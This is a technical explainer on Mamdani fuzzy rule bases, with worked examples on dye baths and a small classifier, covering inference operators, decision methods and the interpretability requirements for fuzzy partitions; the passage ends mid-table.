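# Mamdani fuzzy rule bases with linguistic labels: how they work and what their readability guarantees

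## Fuzzy sets, linguistic labels and Mamdani rules

A Mamdani fuzzy rule base is a model written as IF-THEN rules in words, such as "IF temperature is High and concentration is Low THEN colour yield is Medium". Each label, such as High, stands for a fuzzy set, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible measurement, and the computer calculates with those numbers. The model is named after E. H. Mamdani, an engineer at Queen Mary College in London, who worked with the doctoral student S. Assilian on the automatic control of a small steam engine in the 1970s. Engineers later built industrial controllers in the same way, and machine learning researchers now also use such rules for classification, which means assigning a case to one of several classes. These researchers usually argue that people can read the rules, but whether they can depends largely on what the labels stand for.

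### Membership by degrees

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary, so a number either belongs to the set of numbers above 100 or does not. Many everyday classes have no such boundary. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), the paper that founded the field, gives the class of animals as an example. Dogs clearly belong to it and rocks clearly do not, but starfish and bacteria are doubtful. Zadeh proposed degrees of membership. A fuzzy set over a range of values is a function μ that assigns to each value x a membership degree μ(x) between 0 and 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which μ takes only the values 0 and 1.

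For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a membership degree of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a characterization "precise, albeit subjective". It is precise because the function gives each number an exact degree, and subjective because a person chooses the function.

Suppose an engineer defines three fuzzy sets, named Low, Medium and High, over the temperature of a dye bath. A bath at 118 °C might then be Medium to degree 0.7 and High to degree 0.3. The 0.7 expresses how well 118 °C fits the engineer's notion of Medium. These degrees are not probabilities, because the temperature itself is not in doubt. Zadeh described fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical" for this reason.

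The degrees come from the shape of the function. A common choice is the trapezoid, which four parameters a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d determine completely:

μ(x) = max(0, min(1, (x − a)/(b − a), (d − x)/(d − c)))

The degree is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c, and falls back to 0 at d. If b equals c, the trapezoid becomes a triangle. A set at the end of the scale needs only one slope, so its outer side is vertical and the formula omits the fraction for that side. In the dye-bath example, the engineer might have set Medium to (100, 110, 115, 125) and High to (115, 125, 140, 140). At 118 °C, the falling side of Medium gives (125 − 118)/10 = 0.7, and the rising side of High gives (118 − 115)/10 = 0.3.

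A word that names a fuzzy set in this way is a label, and the fuzzy sets for all the labels of one feature form its fuzzy partition. With Low at (80, 80, 100, 110), the three degrees in the example add up to 1 at every temperature from 80 to 140 °C. A partition whose degrees always add up to 1 is a strong fuzzy partition if each set also reaches 1 somewhere and has no dip in the middle, which is true of any trapezoid.

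### Words as the values of a variable

Zadeh (1973) took the step from fuzzy sets to rules in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*. He argued that as a system grows more complex, a statement about it can hardly be both precise and significant, and that people cope by thinking in labels of fuzzy sets where an analyst would use numbers. A linguistic variable is a feature whose values are words, such as height with the values "tall", "not tall" and "very tall". A rule can then relate two linguistic variables, as in "IF x is small THEN y is large".

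Zadeh (1975) returned to the idea at length in *The concept of a linguistic variable and its application to approximate reasoning*. The standard definition of a linguistic variable has five parts: its name, its set of labels, the range of numbers the labels describe, a grammar for building compound labels such as "not very high", and a rule that assigns a fuzzy set to each label. Most rule bases omit the grammar and use a short, fixed list of labels. They still need the rule that assigns fuzzy sets, because nothing else connects the labels to measurements.

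Zadeh's 1973 paper shows how loose the connection between a label and its fuzzy set can be. It defines low, medium and high on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Low peaks at 0.4 and medium at 0.6. The value 0.5 belongs to both to degree 0.7, while 0.1 does not belong to low at all. Zadeh meant these definitions only to illustrate the notation, but a reader who saw only the word "low" would be unlikely to guess that it excludes 0.1.

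### The steam engine

The first fuzzy rule base to control a real machine came out of an experiment on machine learning. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian tried to have a human operator train a learning controller for a model steam engine, but the controller learned slowly and badly. *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw 1985) adds that a controller starting from nothing did not learn a strategy before the engine ran out of water. Mamdani and Assilian therefore decided to give the learning controller some initial rules of thumb, written in words and translated into numbers by Zadeh's method. These rules controlled the engine so well that further learning only made the strategy worse. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian 1999, a reprint of their 1975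 paper) therefore presents the verbal rules as a result in their own right.

Every ten seconds the controller checked how far the boiler pressure and the engine speed were from their targets and how fast each was changing, then adjusted the heat and the throttle. One rule, in plain words, was that if the pressure is far above its target and is not already returning quickly, the heat should go down sharply. The rules used labels such as Positive Big and Negative Small. On a scale of pressure error that ran in steps from −6 to +6, Positive Big had degree 0.1 at +3, 0.4 at +4, 0.8 at +5 and 1 at +6.

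Assilian began with eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle. The pressure climbed well but then oscillated around its target. Using a program that recorded which rules had contributed to each action, Assilian changed three heater rules, added four more and deleted two throttle rules, leaving fifteen for the heater and nine for the throttle. Assilian did not change the fuzzy sets behind the labels, reasoning that few people would dispute any sensible definition of Positive Big on so coarse a scale, and that changing a definition would affect every rule that used the label.

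Accounts of this work usually describe the rules as an operator's. That operator was Assilian, who had also built the electronics between engine and computer and tested the engine's behaviour. Assilian knew the machine, chose the fuzzy sets and wrote the rules, and so could hardly have found the words in this first Mamdani rule base obscure.

### Eight rules for dyeing polyester

Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, quotes a smaller, more recent example. In eight rules, a textile expert described how the colour yield of polyester dyed at high temperature depends on the temperature, the dyeing time and the concentration of the dye.

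| Rule | IF temperature is | and time is | and concentration is | THEN colour yield is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| 2 | Medium | (any) | High | High |
| 3 | High | (any) | Low | Medium |
| 4 | Low | High | Low | Very low |
| 5 | High | (any) | High | Very high |
| 6 | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| 7 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 8 | Low | Low | High | Low |

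Each "feature is label" entry on the IF side is a condition. A reader who knows nothing about textiles can see from the table that more heat and more dye give a deeper colour, and that extra time does not deepen the colour in a cool, weak bath, since rules 1 and 4 have the same outcome.

Rule 2 holds for any dyeing time, so it applies together with rule 6 at medium temperature, high concentration and low time, and the two rules have different yields as their conclusions. The expert may have meant rule 6 as an exception to rule 2, but the rules in a Mamdani system form an unordered set and all those that apply contribute to the output, so no rule overrides another by being more specific. Three of the twelve possible combinations of labels for temperature, time and concentration have no rule: low temperature and high concentration with a long dyeing time, and medium temperature and low concentration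 with either dyeing time. The model's output for these combinations depends on how far the fuzzy sets of neighbouring labels extend, which the table doesn't show.

To turn the eight rules into a working model, Hüllermeier explains, an engineer has to

- assign a fuzzy set to every label, which gives each variable its fuzzy partition,
- choose numerical operators for "and" and "then",
- fix an inference procedure, and
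- settle how measurements become membership degrees and how the fuzzy result becomes a single number again.

The result is an ordinary function that takes three numbers and returns one. "And", for instance, may mean the smaller of two membership degrees or their product.

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe this as a double level of knowledge representation. The upper level contains the rules in words, and the lower level contains the membership functions and operators, which determine the model's behaviour. The three authors note that the assignment of fuzzy sets to labels is in principle arbitrary, as long as the same label always receives the same fuzzy set. If the engineer in the dye-bath example moves High temperature up by 10 °C, so that it starts at 125 °C instead of 115 °C, a bath at 118 °C is no longer High to any degree. Rules 3 and 5 then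 no longer apply to it, although the table above is unchanged.

Early programs already stored the two levels separately. A paper by Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini, in the workshop proceedings that Mamdani and Gaines (1976) edited as *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, lists two separate sets of data for the steam-engine controller: the fuzzy sets for the individual labels and the rules that combine them. This was good engineering because the designer could revise either one without changing the other, but it also means that someone who reads only the rules doesn't see how the labels are defined.

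### Three kinds of THEN part

In the original Mamdani rule, the THEN part contains a fuzzy set, as in "THEN colour yield is High". When several rules apply, the system merges their conclusions into one fuzzy set over the output, then reduces that set to a number. Assilian used the output value at the peak of the merged set, or the midpoint when two peaks were equal; many later systems use the set's centre of gravity. With either method, the words in the THEN part need fuzzy sets, as those in the IF part do.

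In a classifier, the THEN part names a class instead, for instance "THEN the batch is Faulty". Hüllermeier points out that a class is formally a fuzzy set with a single member, so the classifier can be treated as a special case of Mamdani's form. But the change is substantial, because a controller can blend Medium and High into a yield between the two, whereas there is nothing between Faulty and Acceptable. The simplest procedure finds the best-matching rule for each class, and the only fuzziness is then that a rule can apply to a degree. Other procedures combine the votes of several rules. Hüllermeier nevertheless describes such a classifier as evaluated in the manner of Mamdani and Assilian. Since the name covers both forms, anyone who meets a "Mamdani" model should check which kind of THEN part it has.

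Takagi-Sugeno rules have a formula in the THEN part. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) dates them to 1983. An invented example for the dye bath is: IF temperature is High and concentration is High THEN yield = 4 + 0.1 × temperature + 3 × concentration. The conditions are still in words, but to understand the conclusion a reader must weigh coefficients, as in a regression equation. Hüllermeier observes that with bell-shaped (Gaussian) fuzzy sets these systems are more or less equivalent to radial basis function networks, a type of neural network that few people would call readable. Words in the IF part are evidently not enough to set a model apart from ordinary numerical methods.

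### From author to reader

People expected Mamdani rules to be readable partly because experts already used the form among themselves. Gaines and Shaw reprint instructions from a training manual that tell lime-kiln operators to reduce the kiln speed and the fuel when the burning zone is "drastically low" in temperature. A rule base looked like such a manual in a form that a computer could execute. Alonso and colleagues also cite the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski's "Comprehensibility Postulate", under which the results of computer induction should resemble the descriptions a human expert would produce from the same observations. Rules in words seem well suited to this, since an expert can compare them with domain knowledge, correct one that looks wrong, or add one that is missing.

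According to Alonso and colleagues, until about 1990 researchers assumed that fuzzy systems were inherently readable and published little about readability. That assumption was reasonable for models with a few variables and rules written by an expert, but less so for larger models. With three labels per feature, three features allow 27 combinations of labels and ten allow 59,049, too many for an expert to write a rule for each. Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini had already warned that, outside simple cases, an operator may be unable to describe the whole strategy accurately in words.

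During the 1990s, designers turned to algorithms that extract the rules from data. Some used evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate rule bases by repeated variation and selection, and others borrowed training methods from neural networks. Designers aimed for accuracy, and the rules became complicated. Some researchers objected that fuzzy models are readable only if carefully designed. Work on combining accuracy with readability grew quickly from about 2000. In mixed approaches, an expert supplies the rules, including labels such as High, and an algorithm fits the fuzzy sets to measurements, so the data determine what counts as High. Hüllermeier mentions a successful use of this approach on the dyeing problem.

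Assilian thought the steam-engine controller could learn its membership degrees but advised against it, because this would defeat the linguistic purpose of the method. Any learning, in Assilian's view, should take place at the level of the rules. Methods that fit the fuzzy sets to data go against this advice. Hüllermeier, who doubts that learned rule bases are any more readable than other models, describes the person's role as changing from "producer" to "consumer" of the model. Unlike a producer, who decides what High means before using it in a rule, a consumer has to look up the four numbers of the trapezoid to find out which temperatures the word covers.

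## How a fuzzy rule base classifies a case

A reader who has the trapezoid for a label can turn one measurement into one membership degree. Getting from several degrees to a class takes a further procedure, which Cordón, del Jesus and Herrera (1999), in *A proposal on reasoning methods in fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, treat as a separate component of the classifier, alongside the rules and the fuzzy sets. The procedure has four steps, and the designer has choices to make at most of them.

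### From measurements to firing strengths

A rule can have the form "IF x₁ is A₁ and … and xₙ is Aₙ THEN class c", where each Aᵢ is a label. For a new case, the computer first finds the membership degree μᵢ of each measurement xᵢ in the fuzzy set that Aᵢ names. If a measurement is missing, the computer may use the degree 1 so that the condition has no effect, as Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2025) do in *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems*.

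In the second step, the computer combines the degrees into the rule's firing strength s, usually in one of two ways:

- minimum: s = min(μ₁, …, μₙ)
- product: s = μ₁ × … × μₙ

The minimum and the product are both T-norms, which are operators that behave like "and" on degrees. The order and grouping of the conditions do not matter, a degree of 1 changes nothing, and raising a degree never lowers the result. When all the degrees are 0 or 1, both operators give the same result as ordinary "and". For degrees in between, they can differ a great deal, because the minimum depends only on the least satisfied condition, while every partly satisfied condition lowers the product. A rule with ten conditions, each satisfied to degree 0.8, has a strength of 0.8 under the minimum and about 0.11 under the product.

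Classifiers called "Mamdani" can use different operators to combine the degrees of a rule's conditions. Mamdani's controller used the minimum, but Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, use the product for the strength of a Mamdani rule. Their training method can pick the same condition twice for one rule, which would make no difference under the minimum but squares that condition's degree under the product. Cordón and colleagues mention classifiers that take the average of the degrees, which is not a T-norm. With the average, a rule with two conditions can fire at 0.5 even if one of them is not satisfied at all.

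Many classifiers then multiply the firing strength by a rule weight w. To calculate it, the designer runs the training cases through the rule and adds up their firing strengths, separately for cases in the rule's class and for the others. If the sums are 8 and 2, the certainty degree that Cordón and colleagues use is 8/10 = 0.8. Shiraishi and colleagues subtract the share of the other classes, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Either weight can change which rule scores highest, so a reader needs to see the weights as well as the linguistic labels.

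### Choosing the class

The fourth step turns the weighted strengths into a decision. With a winning rule, the class is that of the rule with the largest w × s. With additive voting, the computer adds up w × s over all the rules for each class and chooses the class with the largest total:

score(c) = sum of w × s over all rules whose THEN part is c

In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) call the rules "sufficient" when the winning rule alone decides the class and "additive" when the rules' strengths add up. The paper concentrates on sufficient rules because they are easier to interpret, with a single rule accounting for each decision.

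Cordón and colleagues object that classifying by the winning rule alone discards the information in the other rules that fire. If a rule base has one unweighted rule for every combination of labels, the strongest rule is always the one that names the best-fitting label on each feature. The classifier then makes the same decisions as a table of ordinary intervals whose boundaries lie where neighbouring fuzzy sets cross, and the membership degrees on either side of a boundary have no effect.

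When no rule fires or two classes tie, Shiraishi and colleagues choose a class at random (in a tie, from the tied classes), whereas Farahbod and Eftekhari (2012), in *Comparison of different T-norm operators in classification problems*, reject the case and give it no class. A reader cannot tell from the printed rules which method a classifier uses.

### A classifier with three rules

Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues give an example small enough to work through completely. A genetic algorithm, one kind of evolutionary algorithm, produced these unweighted rules from synthetic data with two features and three classes:

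- IF X1 is Low THEN class 0
- IF X2 is High THEN class 1
- IF X1 is High THEN class 2

The fuzzy sets are these trapezoids:

| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 up to 1.12, falling to 0 at 4.96 | (1.12, 3.04, 7.09, 9.23) | 0 up to 4.96, rising to 1 at 9.23 |
| X2 | 1 up to −0.52, falling to 0 at 1.19 | (−0.52, 0.34, 2.54, 3.88) | 0 up to 1.19, rising to 1 at 3.88 |

For a case with X1 = 2 and X2 = 3, the strengths are

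- class 0: (4.96 − 2)/(4.96 − 1.12) = 2.96/3.84 ≈ 0.77
- class 1: (3 − 1.19)/(3.88 − 1.19) = 1.81/2.69 ≈ 0.67
- class 2: 0, because 2 is below 4.96

Class 0 wins. If X1 rises to 3 and X2 stays at 3, the strength for class 0 falls to (4.96 − 3)/3.84 = 1.96/3.84 ≈ 0.51, so class 1 wins with its unchanged strength of 0.67. With X2 at 3, the classification changes at X1 ≈ 2.38, where both strengths are 0.67. With X2 at 2, it changes at X1 ≈ 3.80, because X2 is then High only to degree 0.30. A reader can't tell where these boundaries lie from the words "Low" and "High" alone.

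In the second case, X1 = 3 is Medium to degree 0.98 and Low only to degree 0.51. A person choosing among the three labels would presumably call it Medium. But no rule mentions Medium, so that set doesn't affect any decision, and the rule about Low fires at about half strength.

The rules also leave a small gap at exactly X1 = 4.96 with X2 at 1.19 or below, where no rule fires and the formula has no unique answer. Just beside the gap, at X1 = 4.9, class 0 wins with a strength of 0.016. The output is "class 0", the same as for a case with a strength of 0.77.

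### Different classes from the same printed rules

In this example, minimum and product give the same result because each rule has only one condition, and winning rule and additive voting give the same result because each class has only one rule. Most rule bases are not so simple. Suppose a dye works uses three unweighted rules to judge batches:

- IF temperature is High and concentration is High THEN Faulty
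- IF time is Medium and acidity is Low THEN Acceptable
- IF acidity is Medium THEN Faulty

For one batch, temperature and concentration are both High to degree 0.6, time is Medium to degree 0.5, and acidity is Low to degree 0.8 and Medium to degree 0.2. The rules, in order, have strengths 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 under the minimum, and 0.36, 0.40 and 0.2 under the product.

| "And" | Decision | Faulty | Acceptable | Class |
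|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Winning rule | 0.60 | 0.50 | Faulty |
| Minimum | Additive voting | 0.80 | 0.50 | Faulty |
| Product | Winning rule | 0.36 | 0.40 | Acceptable |
| Product | Additive voting | 0.56 | 0.40 | Faulty |

When the winning rule decides the class, switching from the minimum to the product changes the class, and then switching from the winning rule to additive voting changes it back. All four rows use the same rules and fuzzy sets.

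How much this matters on real data depends on which choice one looks at. Farahbod and Eftekhari compared nine T-norms on twelve data sets. The accuracies for minimum and product never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points, and on a set of diabetes cases both were 69.40%. The two operators may still have made different decisions, since two classifiers can be equally accurate and wrong about different people. They also rebuilt the rules and weights for each operator, so their figures don't show how many decisions would change if only the operator changed.

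Cordón and colleagues tested the last step more directly by applying different decision methods to the same unweighted rules. They used 768 diabetes cases and held back 30% of them from training to use as a test set. The winning rule classified 64.88% of the test cases correctly and additive voting 72.11%, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7% of them. When the rules carried certainty degrees, the winning rule did slightly better than additive voting, with 73.23% against 72.21%.

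Shiraishi and colleagues also kept the trained rules fixed and changed only the decision method. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes. On diabetes data, after 50 passes through the training cases, additive voting scored 66.44 and the winning rule 57.81. Additive voting also ranked higher on average over 30 data sets, but not on every one. On data about smokers, after ten passes, the winning rule scored 82.71 and additive voting 71.17, so neither method is simply the correct way to read the rules.

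Shiraishi and colleagues propose another decision method, which accounts for how weakly a rule fires. In the simplest case, a rule that fires for class 0 with strength 0.51 assigns a belief of 0.51 to that class and the remaining 0.49 to "I don't know". A formula from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, then combines the beliefs from all the rules that fire. For the three-rule classifier at X1 = 3 and X2 = 3, class 1 receives 0.50, class 0 receives 0.25, and 0.24 remains as "I don't know". Class 1 still wins, but the user can also see how much belief is uncommitted. In the experiments, this method scored significantly higher than both of the others over the 30 data sets.

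### Why classifiers leave out Mamdani's last step

The original Mamdani form, with a fuzzy set B over a numerical output y in each THEN part, arrives at its number in three operations:

- clip each rule's THEN set at the rule's firing strength: μₖ′(y) = min(sₖ, μ_Bₖ(y))
- merge the clipped sets by taking the highest value at each y: μ(y) = maxₖ μₖ′(y)
- reduce the merged set to its centre of gravity: y* = ∫ y μ(y) dy / ∫ μ(y) dy

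The dye bath at 118 °C was Medium to degree 0.7 and High to degree 0.3. Suppose one rule says that if the temperature is Medium, the yield is Medium, and another says that if the temperature is High, the yield is High. Medium yield is a triangle from 10 to 30 with its peak at 20, and High yield is a triangle from 20 to 40 with its peak at 30. Clipping the first triangle at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, then merging them, gives a shape that is tall on the left and low on the right. Its centre of gravity is about 23.3.

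This last operation is defuzzification. Pham and Castellani (2002), in *Action aggregation and defuzzification in Mamdani-type fuzzy systems*, compare the centre of gravity with the mean of maxima, which takes the middle of the highest part of the merged set. In the dye bath, the mean of maxima gives 20 and jumps to 30 as the temperature passes 120 °C, because it uses only the most strongly activated conclusion, while the centre of gravity changes gradually. Clipping is also only one option. Rudolph (2025), in the lecture notes *Computational Intelligence*, attributes the minimum to Mamdani and the product, which shrinks the THEN set instead of cutting off its top, to Larsen, and notes that neither is a logical implication.

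When a rule's THEN part is a class, its output set has only one member, so clipping leaves a single spike as high as the rule's firing strength. Merging the rules' outputs then keeps the highest spike for each class. Classes have no numerical scale, so the classifier can't calculate a centre of gravity and instead picks the class with the highest spike. This is the same as choosing the class of the winning rule, the one that fires most strongly. If merging adds the spikes for each class instead of taking the maximum, the result is additive voting. Hüllermeier notes that without defuzzification, fuzzy inference loses its smooth interpolation between rules, which is much of its appeal.

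### What a reader can recompute

A Mamdani classifier offers one exact guarantee, that anyone who has the whole model can recompute every decision by hand and see which rules contributed to it and how much. The whole model consists of the rules, the fuzzy partitions, the operators, any weights and the treatment of ties. For the three-rule classifier, a reader needs to know only the three rules, the end points of the three slopes they use, and that the strongest rule wins.

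Such a recalculation can reveal an error in a paper's summary of its rules. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that when X2 is not High at all, a case goes to class 0 if X1 is Low to any degree and to class 1 otherwise. But if X1 = 8 and X2 = 0, X1 is High to degree (8 − 4.96)/4.27 ≈ 0.71 and neither of the other rules fires, so the class is 2. The paper's formal rules also give class 2, so only the summary is wrong.

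The printed rules, even together with the fuzzy sets, do not guarantee that a reader can work out the classifier's decision. In the classifiers of Shiraishi and colleagues, a rule that has matched too few training cases takes no part in decisions, and additive voting multiplies a rule's strength by the number of copies accumulated in training. A reader who did not know this would add up the wrong rules with the wrong weights. These rule bases may also hold up to 2,000 rules, counting copies, so working out a single decision by hand, though possible, could take hours.

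## When a fuzzy set deserves its label

Few people will recompute a decision by hand, so someone who reads "IF temperature is High" normally assumes that a hotter bath is at least as High and that a fully High bath can't also be Low. The definition of a fuzzy set guarantees neither, so researchers have proposed requirements that the sets should meet. Alonso and colleagues arrange these by level, from the single fuzzy set up to the whole rule base, and note that some are controversial. The requirements on sets and partitions concern what the words mean, while counts of rules and conditions measure only how much there is to read.

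### A single set

A fuzzy set is normal if at least one value belongs to it to degree 1. Alonso and colleagues argue that a concept should have at least one full example. Suppose that High peaks at 0.6. A reader would expect a very hot bath to satisfy "temperature is High" completely, but it can satisfy the condition only to degree 0.6. The low peak acts like a weight that isn't written in the rule, so a rule with this condition always loses to a competing rule that fires at 0.65.

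A fuzzy set is convex if, for any three values x < y < z, the middle value belongs to it at least as much as the less fitting of the outer two:

μ(y) ≥ min(μ(x), μ(z))

The convexity requirement rules out only dips, so a bell-shaped set counts as convex although its curve is not convex in the geometric sense. Without the requirement, a learned Medium could peak at 105 °C and 125 °C and fall to 0 at 115 °C. A reader who knew that 105 °C and 125 °C were both Medium would assume that 115 °C was too, and would expect a rule to apply where it doesn't.

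A fuzzy set is continuous if its membership degree never jumps. Alonso and colleagues argue that most such concepts come from perceiving stimuli that vary continuously, so the sets should be continuous too. If High jumps from 0 to 1 at 120 °C, baths just below and just above that temperature get opposite treatment even though no operator could tell them apart, and a reader couldn't know this from the label. Ordinary intervals jump like this, but a reader of a fuzzy rule base has some right to expect gradual change.

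### The labels of one feature together

Labels such as Low, Medium and High have an order, and their fuzzy sets should have the same one. The order can fail even when the peaks are in the right places. Pota and Esposito (2015), in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, point out that bell-shaped (Gaussian) sets of unequal width always break this order somewhere. Suppose Medium centres on 110 °C with a standard deviation of 20 and High on 125 °C with a standard deviation of 5. At 140 °C, Medium still has a degree of 0.32, while High has dropped to 0.01. The hottest bath therefore fires mainly the rules about Medium, and a reader who assumed that more heat means a higher degree of High would predict the wrong class.

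The sets should also be distinguishable, since different words suggest different things. Two measures of overlap are common. A similarity measure compares the area that two sets share with the area that they cover together:

S(A, B) = ∫ min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx / ∫ max(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx

The possibility measure is the height of the highest point that the two sets share:

Π(A, B) = maxₓ min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x))

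For the engineer's Medium (100, 110, 115, 125) and High (115, 125, 140, 140), the shared area is a triangle of 2.5, the total area is 32.5, and S is about 0.08. The two sets cross at 120 °C with degree 0.5, so Π = 0.5. The two measures can give very different results. If a label Moderate were added with the trapezoid (110, 112, 113, 115), which lies inside the flat top of Medium, its similarity to Medium would be only 0.2, because Moderate is so narrow, but the possibility would be 1. A bath at 112 °C would be fully Moderate and fully Medium, yet a reader would suppose that a rule about Moderate and a rule about Medium dealt with different baths. Possibility shows this overlap much more clearly than similarity does.

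Sets that are too far apart leave gaps. Coverage requires that every value x in the range belongs to at least one of the feature's sets A₁, …, A_M to some minimum degree, usually 0.5:

maxₘ μₘ(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x

If the sets don't cover the whole range, readers will still treat "Low, Medium, High" as a complete list and assume that a bath that is clearly neither Low nor High must be Medium, when it may be none of them. More overlap between neighbouring sets improves coverage but makes the sets harder to distinguish. Alonso and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to let neighbours cross at a membership degree of exactly 0.5. Zadeh's illustrative low and medium overlap more than that, since both contain the value 0.5 to degree 0.7.

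An algorithm that adjusts the sets needs to know how badly a partition fails as well as whether it fails. Pota and Esposito use two penalties from earlier work. In their simplest form, with Σ(x) for the sum of all the degrees at x and ε for the coverage threshold, they amount to

- too much overlap: J_D = ∫ max(0, Σ(x) − 1)² dx
- too little coverage: J_C = ∫ max(0, ε − Σ(x))² dx

The coverage penalty is weaker than the condition above because it depends on the sum of the membership degrees. If three labels each have a degree of 0.2, the sum is 0.6 and the penalty does not apply, though none of them describes the value well.

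The number of labels should also be small enough for people to remember. Alonso and colleagues recommend three to five, and at most nine. With a dozen shades between Very low and Very high, a reader will probably treat neighbouring words as synonyms, although they are different sets in the model. Special values should fully belong to the appropriate set. For example, 37 °C should fully belong to "normal" body temperature, and the top of the scale to High. Zadeh's low, which excluded the value 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, violates this at the bottom end. But Pota and Esposito think a set built around a special value is necessary only if somebody expressly asks for it.

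### What a strong fuzzy partition guarantees

A strong fuzzy partition, also called a Ruspini partition, meets several of these requirements because its sets are normal and convex and their degrees always add up to 1. The core of a set is the region where its degree is 1. To derive the useful consequences, let x be a value between the cores of two neighbouring labels A and B.

1. At any value in the core of B, the degree of B is 1. Since all the degrees add up to 1, every other label has degree 0 there.
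2. Take a third label C whose core lies beyond that of B. If C had a positive degree at x, convexity would give it a positive degree everywhere between x and its own core, including in the core of B. But C is 0 there, so it must also be 0 at x.
3. Labels whose cores lie on the other side of A drop out in the same way. Only A and B are left, and their degrees add up to 1.
4. Of two numbers that add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5.

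So every value belongs to at most two labels, and to at least one of them with degree 0.5 or more. By the same argument, values outside the outermost cores belong only to the end label, which must then have degree 1, so the hottest possible bath is fully High. Two neighbouring labels can never both exceed 0.5, and if their sets are continuous, both equal 0.5 at some point between their cores. Coverage and possibility are then both exactly 0.5, the compromise that Alonso and colleagues describe. Both of Pota and Esposito's penalties are 0.

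Adding degrees also makes sense in such a partition. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) does this for conditions such as "at most Medium", whose degree is the sum of the degrees of Low and Medium. The sum is a trapezoid with one slope, and it equals 1 minus the degree of High, which is the usual fuzzy definition of "not High". A reader can therefore treat "at most Medium" and "not High" as the same condition.

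A strong partition guarantees less than its name suggests. Ordinary intervals, with Medium meaning everything from 110 to 120 °C, also form a strong partition, because the definition does not require continuity. The four steps also do not refer to temperature.

### Words as a system of relations

The requirements so far look like a list that somebody assembled from good sense. Bodenhofer and Bauer tried to derive them from a single idea, first in the book chapter *A Formal Model of Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* (2003) and then in a revised article, *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* (2005). They observe that almost everyone has an intuitive understanding of "small", "medium" and "large" without knowing any numbers, and attribute it mostly to elementary relations between the words. Small comes before medium, and whatever is large is also at least medium. A linguistic variable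 is interpretable, on their definition, if the fuzzy sets preserve such relations. Formally, let S(u) be the fuzzy set for the expression u. For every relation R between expressions there must be a matching relation Q between fuzzy sets, such that

R(u, v) implies Q(S(u), S(v))

Their first example has the three adjectives on a scale from 0 to 100, plus the adverbs "at least" and "at most", which gives nine expressions. The relations are order ("small" before "medium") and inclusion ("at least large" within "at least medium"). On the side of the fuzzy sets, inclusion means that the degree in one set never exceeds the degree in the other. The adverbs have formulas:

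- "at least A" at x is the highest degree that A reaches at x or below it
- "at most A" at x is the highest degree that A reaches at x or above it

Set A comes before set B if "at least B" lies within "at least A" and "at most A" lies within "at most B".

Suppose small is (0, 0, 20, 40), medium is (20, 40, 60, 80) and large is (60, 80, 100, 100). "At least medium" is then 0 up to 20, rises to 1 at 40 and stays there, while "at least small" is 1 everywhere, so the inclusion holds. The other comparisons work out in the same way. Now suppose medium lies to the left of small, as in a bad setting that Bodenhofer and Bauer draw, with medium at (0, 5, 10, 20) and small at (10, 20, 30, 40). At x = 15, "at least medium" has degree 1 and "at least small" only 0.5. Anyone reasoning from the words would wrongly conclude that whatever is at least medium in this model is also at least small.

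Bodenhofer and Bauer prove that when the fuzzy sets for small, medium and large are normal, checking their order is enough, because all the other relations among the nine expressions follow from it. The result is rather weak because, as they note, all three words could share the same fuzzy set and still pass, since ordering and inclusion both hold between a set and itself.

They therefore add "and", "or", "empty" and "anything", which brings the number of expressions to 173 and introduces more relations that a speaker would accept. "Small and at least medium" should be empty. "Small or medium" should mean the same as "at most medium", and "at least large" the same as "large", since nothing lies beyond large. Their second theorem is that normal sets preserve all these relations if and only if the sets are in the right order, are convex and add up to 1 everywhere, which makes them a strong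 fuzzy partition. This is the best argument for strong partitions in the literature, because it derives the shape of the sets from how people use the words.

Whether combined labels behave as their words suggest depends on how the model calculates "and" and "or". Bodenhofer and Bauer use the Łukasiewicz operators, which turn two degrees a and b into max(a + b − 1, 0) for "and" and min(a + b, 1) for "or". They say they chose these operators for simplicity and because they fit strong partitions. At x = 30, small and medium both have degree 0.5, and "small and at least medium" has degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, as it should, because the conditions contradict each other. The minimum would give 0.5 and the product 0.25. Most Mamdani classifiers use one of those two, so a rule with the contradictory conditions "age is Low and age is Medium" would fire in them even though the partition is strong. *A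 Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) avoids the problem by never letting a rule use the same feature twice.

### Cointension

Bodenhofer and Bauer began with the question of whether the fuzzy sets correspond to what people understand by the words. Their theorems answer it for the relations between words, but they say nothing about where on the scale a word belongs. Take two partitions of body temperature, in °C:

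| | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
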